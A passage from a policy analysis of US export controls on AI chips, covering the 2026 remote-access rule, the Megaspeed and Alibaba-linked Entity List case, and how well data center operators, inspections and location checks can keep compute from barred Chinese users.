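If an operator in Malaysia turns a startup away, the startup can try an American cloud company with a data center there. The American company may have chips available sooner because of the exemption described in The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026), but it still has to check its customers.

Buying chips is a poor substitute for renting compute. The supplier would need a license to ship them to the startup in Malaysia. According to Mondaq, BIS's guidance is that the supplier should also get a statement from the data center that the buyer has permission to operate there and that the building can support the servers. The startup would therefore still need the operator's cooperation.

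The German startup could rent compute for training in many other places, including Germany, which is not among the countries with the new license requirement. A hospital software company that must keep Malaysian patients' records in Malaysia cannot rent elsewhere, and neither can a company whose product needs a very fast response from nearby machines. The shortage of suppliers will therefore hurt some startups far more than others.

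### What the official figures leave out

The dollar amounts in these cases are illustrations, and BIS's estimates cannot replace them because they cover the paperwork of applicants and exporters. When BIS eased reviews for some chip exports to China in January 2026, it expected 100 more applications a year at 29.7 minutes each. That comes to 49.5 hours, but BIS put the increase at 28.3 hours and did not explain the difference.

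BIS did not estimate in either that rule or the October 2024 rule how much time tenants would spend answering questions, how many would be refused by operators, or how many days of training they would lose.

By December 5, 2026, the remote-access rule had been in force for only sixteen days, which left little time to measure its effects. Startups, cloud providers and trade bodies can send evidence to BIS until January 19, 2027, under docket number BIS-2026-0628. Morrison Foerster suggests that affected companies consider raising concerns directly or through trade associations. The most useful comments would include numbers, such as how many days passed between asking for a price and getting access, how many hours were spent proving ownership, and how often operators refused customers who turned out to have no Chinese parent.

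### What startups could gain from approval in advance

BIS designed Data Center VEU to make chip exports "quick and reliable," and tenants could benefit from that as much as operators. If a Malaysian operator orders 1,024 H100s and a license delays them by 90 days, startups lose the chance to rent 2.2 million chip-hours. An approved operator could have rented out the chips as soon as they arrived. The actual loss might be smaller, because a supplier can apply for the license while the factory is still making the servers.

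The more often an operator places orders, the more approvals Data Center VEU would have saved it. An operator that expands four times a year needs the US government's agreement each time under ordinary licensing, but would have needed only one approval under Data Center VEU. The best evidence that this matters is BIS's estimate that the loss of validated status for the chip factories in China would generate 1,000 extra license applications a year.

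In Malaysia, advance approval could also help a local operator compete with American companies that no longer need to wait. More competition could lower prices and give a startup another option if its first operator refuses it. This fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's aim, stated when it announced the remote-access rule, of promoting American technology abroad for legitimate commercial purposes.

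Startups would get these benefits only if the operator rented the new chips to them. The operator might instead rent the whole shipment to one large customer, because a single customer would be easier to check and to report to BIS. A host government that wants more capacity for small companies could, when negotiating its assurances with the US government, ask the operator to reserve some for them.

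## Does screening by data center operators keep chips from barred users?

Data Center VEU and the remote-access rule both rely on operators to identify their tenants and refuse the barred ones. An operator can do this only if it is willing and has enough information. US officials have been investigating one large operator since 2024 for possible export violations, and even a willing operator has only partial information about who its tenants are and what they do.

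### What investigators suspect Megaspeed of

The operator under investigation is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave this account of the case:

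- **2024:** Commerce notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation.
- **May 2025:** Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect the company and interview Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time.
- **After the inspection:** The Justice Department takes the lead in the criminal investigation.

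Investigators were looking into whether Megaspeed had moved chips into China without licenses, and whether it was in practice a Chinese company despite its Singapore registration, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. If it was in practice a Chinese company, the headquarters test would have required a license for every advanced chip it bought.

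*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a further suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to its chips. Before November 2026, selling such access was largely lawful for an operator that was not itself Chinese. News reports often treat these suspicions as one, but only the first involves chips entering China.

None of these inquiries has led to public charges. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no charges or court filings as of December 1. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

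On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the reason was a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can meet that standard without showing that any chip was diverted. One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026) reports that Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and denies any diversion.

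Bloomberg reports that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72 rack, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). If the reporting is right, controlled hardware reached Shanghai, but this doesn't prove that Megaspeed supplied it.

People also disagree about how the US government handled the case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce investigation stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators. The Times relied mostly on unnamed officials. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book," and the joint statement describes an ordinary handover to the Justice Department. Either way, seventeen months passed between the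 inspection and the Entity List designation.

### What the suppliers could have noticed

Nvidia gave Megaspeed its "stamp of approval" within four days of the company's creation in 2023, according to Bloomberg. That left Nvidia little time to examine the company's owners, customers and finances.

A supplier that checked only Megaspeed's registration date could have taken it for an established company. BIS treats a buyer with no history before October 2022 as a possible warning sign, but AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) dates the company's incorporation to 2015, under the name 7Road International. If both accounts are right, Bloomberg's date refers to the start of the cloud business, eight years after incorporation.

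Megaspeed imported Nvidia equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand and did not explain where the money came from, according to Thairath Online. Internal records that Reuters reviewed suggest where at least some of it came from. The records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). They include a refundable $2.12 billion deposit from Apex for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion Apex order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

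A supplier that asked who was paying might have found Alibaba. Liang reports that Apex's registered address is in a Singapore building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease. An operator could easily have identified this tenant, and Megaspeed presumably knew who it was. The legal question was whether Megaspeed had bought chips "for" Alibaba. If it had, the 2023 headquarters test already required a license.

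The records do not show who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese companies logged in remotely, and they contain no evidence that any hardware reached China.

Megaspeed also bought from Aivres Systems, a California server manufacturer with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia therefore had to know who was buying from its own customer. Nvidia told Reuters that its policy is to follow the government's sanctions and prohibited-user lists, and that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company. But checking those lists catches only companies the government has already named, and neither Megaspeed nor Apex was on the Entity List when Megaspeed recorded these contracts.

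### How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

The available figures suggest that Chinese companies rent far more than a few thousand chips abroad, so imperfect screening probably matters. None of these figures is a direct count.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets an upper limit on the computing power Chinese companies could be renting. It starts with the AI chips sold from 2022 through 2025, which had the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. After further deductions, including capacity set aside for leading US AI labs at data centers that opened as late as May 2026, about 9 million remain for commercial rental to all customers worldwide, including Chinese companies.

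Another approach compares the chips Chinese companies have with what they seem to need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the supply, and a companion ChinaTalk analysis estimates demand. If demand exceeds supply, chips rented abroad may account for the gap. But both analyses arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork. A 10% error in either total is about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so this method could easily miss a large rental market.

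Contracts give a smaller but firmer figure. The two Apex entries both work out at about $3.45 million per system, which is in the range of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Suppose each system is such a rack, each chip has the B200's TPP of 36,000, and the entries cover different machines:

1,055 systems × 72 chips × 36,000 = about 2.7 billion TPP.

That equals roughly 173,000 H100s, which is about 2% of the 9 million available to rent and 228 times the threshold in the remote-access rule. Some of these systems may never have arrived, since the records show contracts rather than working machines. But this is only one tenant at one operator, and Reuters had reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in Southeast Asia.

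Estimates of smuggling are separate from these figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median is 660,000, about a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, compared with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. The difference of 800,000 is more than four times the size of the two Apex contracts, which suggests that outside estimates of the total are very uncertain.

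Chinese customers could rent chips legally instead of smuggling them. A data center executive in Singapore told reporters that renting was "an obvious choice" for those who wanted the best hardware and a lawful arrangement, according to TechSpot. Such customers had no reason to hide their ownership before November 2026, but now they do, so past experience with Chinese tenants may make screening look easier than it will be.

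### How a barred customer gets past an honest operator

A company can hide its ownership of a tenant by putting several other companies between them. Suppose a firm in Shenzhen arranges for a consultant to own a holding company in a place that doesn't publish shareholders' names, and the holding company owns the tenant, a startup in Singapore. The operator can trace the startup to the consultant, but the consultant may hold the shares for the Shenzhen firm under a private agreement that appears in no register. Asking for more documents won't reveal the firm's role if the tenant supplies genuine documents but no one discloses the agreement.

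Resellers cause a different problem. The operator may know that a reseller has audited accounts and a long history, but know nothing about the companies that rent from it. Even if the operator demands the names of those companies, it relies on the reseller to check them, and the reseller earns money from each one it accepts.

After a tenant signs, its owners may sell the company, or an employee may give the login details to someone else. Suppose a barred company then uses the account for 60 days, and a check during that time would expose it. An operator that checks once a year on a random date has a 16% chance of catching it (60 ÷ 365). Checking every quarter raises the chance to about 66%, but takes four times as much work from the operator and every honest tenant.

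A rejected customer can try elsewhere, too. If each operator catches a disguised customer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five accepts it is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

In practice, the operators may all consult the same registers and make the same mistakes, so the chance could be lower. They could also share the names of companies they refuse. That would make repeated attempts harder, but if one operator rejected a startup by mistake, every other operator might then refuse it too.

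### What an operator can see of a tenant's work

An operator can measure power use and network traffic without reading a tenant's files. A conventional training run for a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and they exchange data at regular intervals. The load on a system that answers the public's questions usually rises and falls with the time of day. These patterns can expose a tenant that said it was running a shopping app but is training a large model, although reinforcement learning makes training much harder to distinguish from answering questions.

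They don't show who wanted the model. Login addresses are also weak evidence of where users are, because an engineer in Shanghai can connect through a rented server in Singapore and appear to be in Singapore.

The operator could inspect tenants' data, but many tenants would refuse to put patient records or trade secrets on its machines if it did. Some recent chips also support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in the chip's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. This is useful to honest tenants, but it also keeps the operator from reading a dishonest tenant's data.

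The threshold in the remote-access rule fits these limits reasonably well because it is based on quantity and ownership, but the exception for recommender systems fits them badly because it depends on use.

### What inspections and reports can add

Singapore's authorities helped with the inspection of Megaspeed, and BIS would need similar help almost anywhere. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not "enforce America's export controls" but facilitates American checks, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026).

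One host government may not be able to establish where chips end up. Megaspeed's main data centers are in Malaysia, and Wong said the chips in question only passed through Singapore, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports. In a separate case in 2025, Singaporean authorities were investigating servers that had gone to Malaysia, and minister K. Shanmugam could not say whether they had stayed there, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

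Inspectors who do reach the right building can find missing hardware without counting every chip. Suppose 200 of a site's 10,000 chips are gone. If inspectors pick 100 serial numbers at random from a complete inventory and ask to see those chips, they have about an 87% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The method fails if the operator can choose the sample or has enough warning to borrow chips from another site. It also doesn't show who is using the chips, because a chip rented to a barred company is still at the site.

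BIS did not mention additional inspectors when it announced the remote-access rule. How many inspectors it needs depends on how many operators it intends to monitor. Suppose a team of two can visit 40 sites a year. If the ten operators BIS expected to apply for Data Center VEU had three sites each, one team could visit all 30 sites each year. BIS would need 25 teams to visit 1,000 data centers a year. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) describes Commerce as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. That could make enforcement harder, because operators that get little guidance on what to look for will probably send BIS fewer useful warnings.

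Half-yearly reports could help BIS decide where to send its inspectors. Cryptopolitan reports that Megaspeed's imports did not match the chips in its known data centers. Under Data Center VEU, BIS would have received an inventory every six months and could have compared it with suppliers' sales records. A dishonest operator could submit a false inventory, but to avoid detection, its numbers would have to match records it did not control.

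The customer lists in those reports soon go out of date, but they could also help BIS detect a Chinese company that splits its rentals among unrelated operators to stay under the threshold. No single operator can see the company's total. BIS could see it if all the operators reported their customers, but the remote-access rule appears not to require them to do so routinely.

The supply-side ChinaTalk analysis calls for a "know your customer" scheme, or something similar, covering all cloud providers, because the US government otherwise can't tell how China uses rented computing power. Such a scheme would also improve researchers' estimates if BIS published totals. It would give the government far more tenants' names than Data Center VEU could have.

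### Checking where the chips are

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The timing test that BIS suggested in January 2025 is one way to do this. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal through optical fiber takes at least 38 milliseconds to make the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shanghai.

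A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply limits how far away the chip can be. The smuggler could still cheat by having another machine near Singapore answer for the missing chip, so each chip needs a secret key that others can't copy. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because a congested network can make a chip in Johor appear to be in China. A government that treated every slow reply as proof of smuggling would accuse many honest operators.

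Location checks would have helped investigate the suspicion that Megaspeed sent chips to China, but would not have helped detect remote access. The table shows what each measure covers.

| How a barred user gets computing power | Customer checks by an honest operator | Counting chips on site | Location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the chips to China | No | Yes | Yes |
| The operator has hidden Chinese owners | No | No | No |
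| A Chinese tenant uses a front company | Sometimes | No | No |
| A reseller passes on the capacity | If the reseller names its customers | No | No |
| A lawful tenant trains a model for a barred client | Rarely | No | No |

The government's record also suggests that physical smuggling is easier to prove. In their joint statement, Commerce and Justice reported six investigations with seventeen defendants, all involving the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars in total.

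### The argument over remote access

Supporters of stricter controls say that a company training a model gets the same benefit from a chip whether it rents or owns it. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's statement on the remote-access rule, chairman John Moolenaar said the most advanced US chips are "simply not for sale" to China. By that logic, they should not be rented to China either. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access directly, but someone would still have to identify who was logging in.

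There is also a case for leaving some rental open, because a foreign operator can cut off a tenant and BIS can pressure the operator through its future chip supplies. Chips inside China are harder to shut off. If a ban pushes customers from renting to smuggling, the United States can no longer monitor them and may gain little. How much this matters depends on how easily smugglers could meet the extra demand, and Epoch AI's median estimate suggests they already operate on a large scale.

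Chip makers and cloud companies warn that customers they have to refuse will turn to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba's plans partly support this. The company said in November that it was relying on progress in its own chips to reduce the long-term effect of the limits on remote access, according to ChinaTechNews. It also expected its AI revenue growth to slow in 2027 and recover only by 2028. If the limits are partly causing that slowdown, they have an effect, at least until Chinese chips improve.

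FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) rejects a related argument, that American chip makers need Chinese revenue to pay for research. It says US labs, allies and other customers cannot buy enough computing power, so someone else will buy any chip that China doesn't get. That answers the revenue argument well while the shortage lasts, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about Chinese chip makers, which gain customers and experience whenever a company like Alibaba has to use domestic hardware.

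Others worry about the effect on companies outside China. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, warned that attempts to close the cloud gap could unintentionally stifle AI innovation. Startups would most likely be affected in the way already described, with operators refusing small customers because it is cheaper than checking them.

US policy on China makes the strict position harder to defend. In January 2026, the administration reopened a way to sell H200 chips to China and the House voted to restrict remote access. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says this sent mixed signals about US goals. A customer in Shenzhen that owns its chips is harder to supervise than one that rents them in Malaysia. The government can reply that it capped the number and power of chips that can be sold to China, but it could have put similar caps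 on rentals.

*New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) considers the new rule's implications for industry and for competition with China. The choice of which operators to trust affects both. Approving a small group in advance, as Data Center VEU was meant to do, would let BIS concentrate its inspectors on a few companies and give those companies a valuable status to protect. It would also favor large operators and leave startups with fewer places to rent computing power.

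The reliability of an approval depends on the investigation behind it. Nvidia approved Megaspeed in four days, while the committee for Data Center VEU had 30 days and could pause the deadline to ask for more information. Even a month may not be enough to uncover a private shareholding agreement, so checks after approval matter at least as much as those before it.

A list of trusted operators also does little to control other operators, because a barred customer refused by a trusted operator can go to one outside the program. BIS would still need a rule that covered everyone, or would have to keep chips from operators it had not approved. It could combine a trusted list with controls on other operators by using the license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Local operators there could receive an exemption like the one American companies already have, in return for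 inventories, customer reports and regular inspections.
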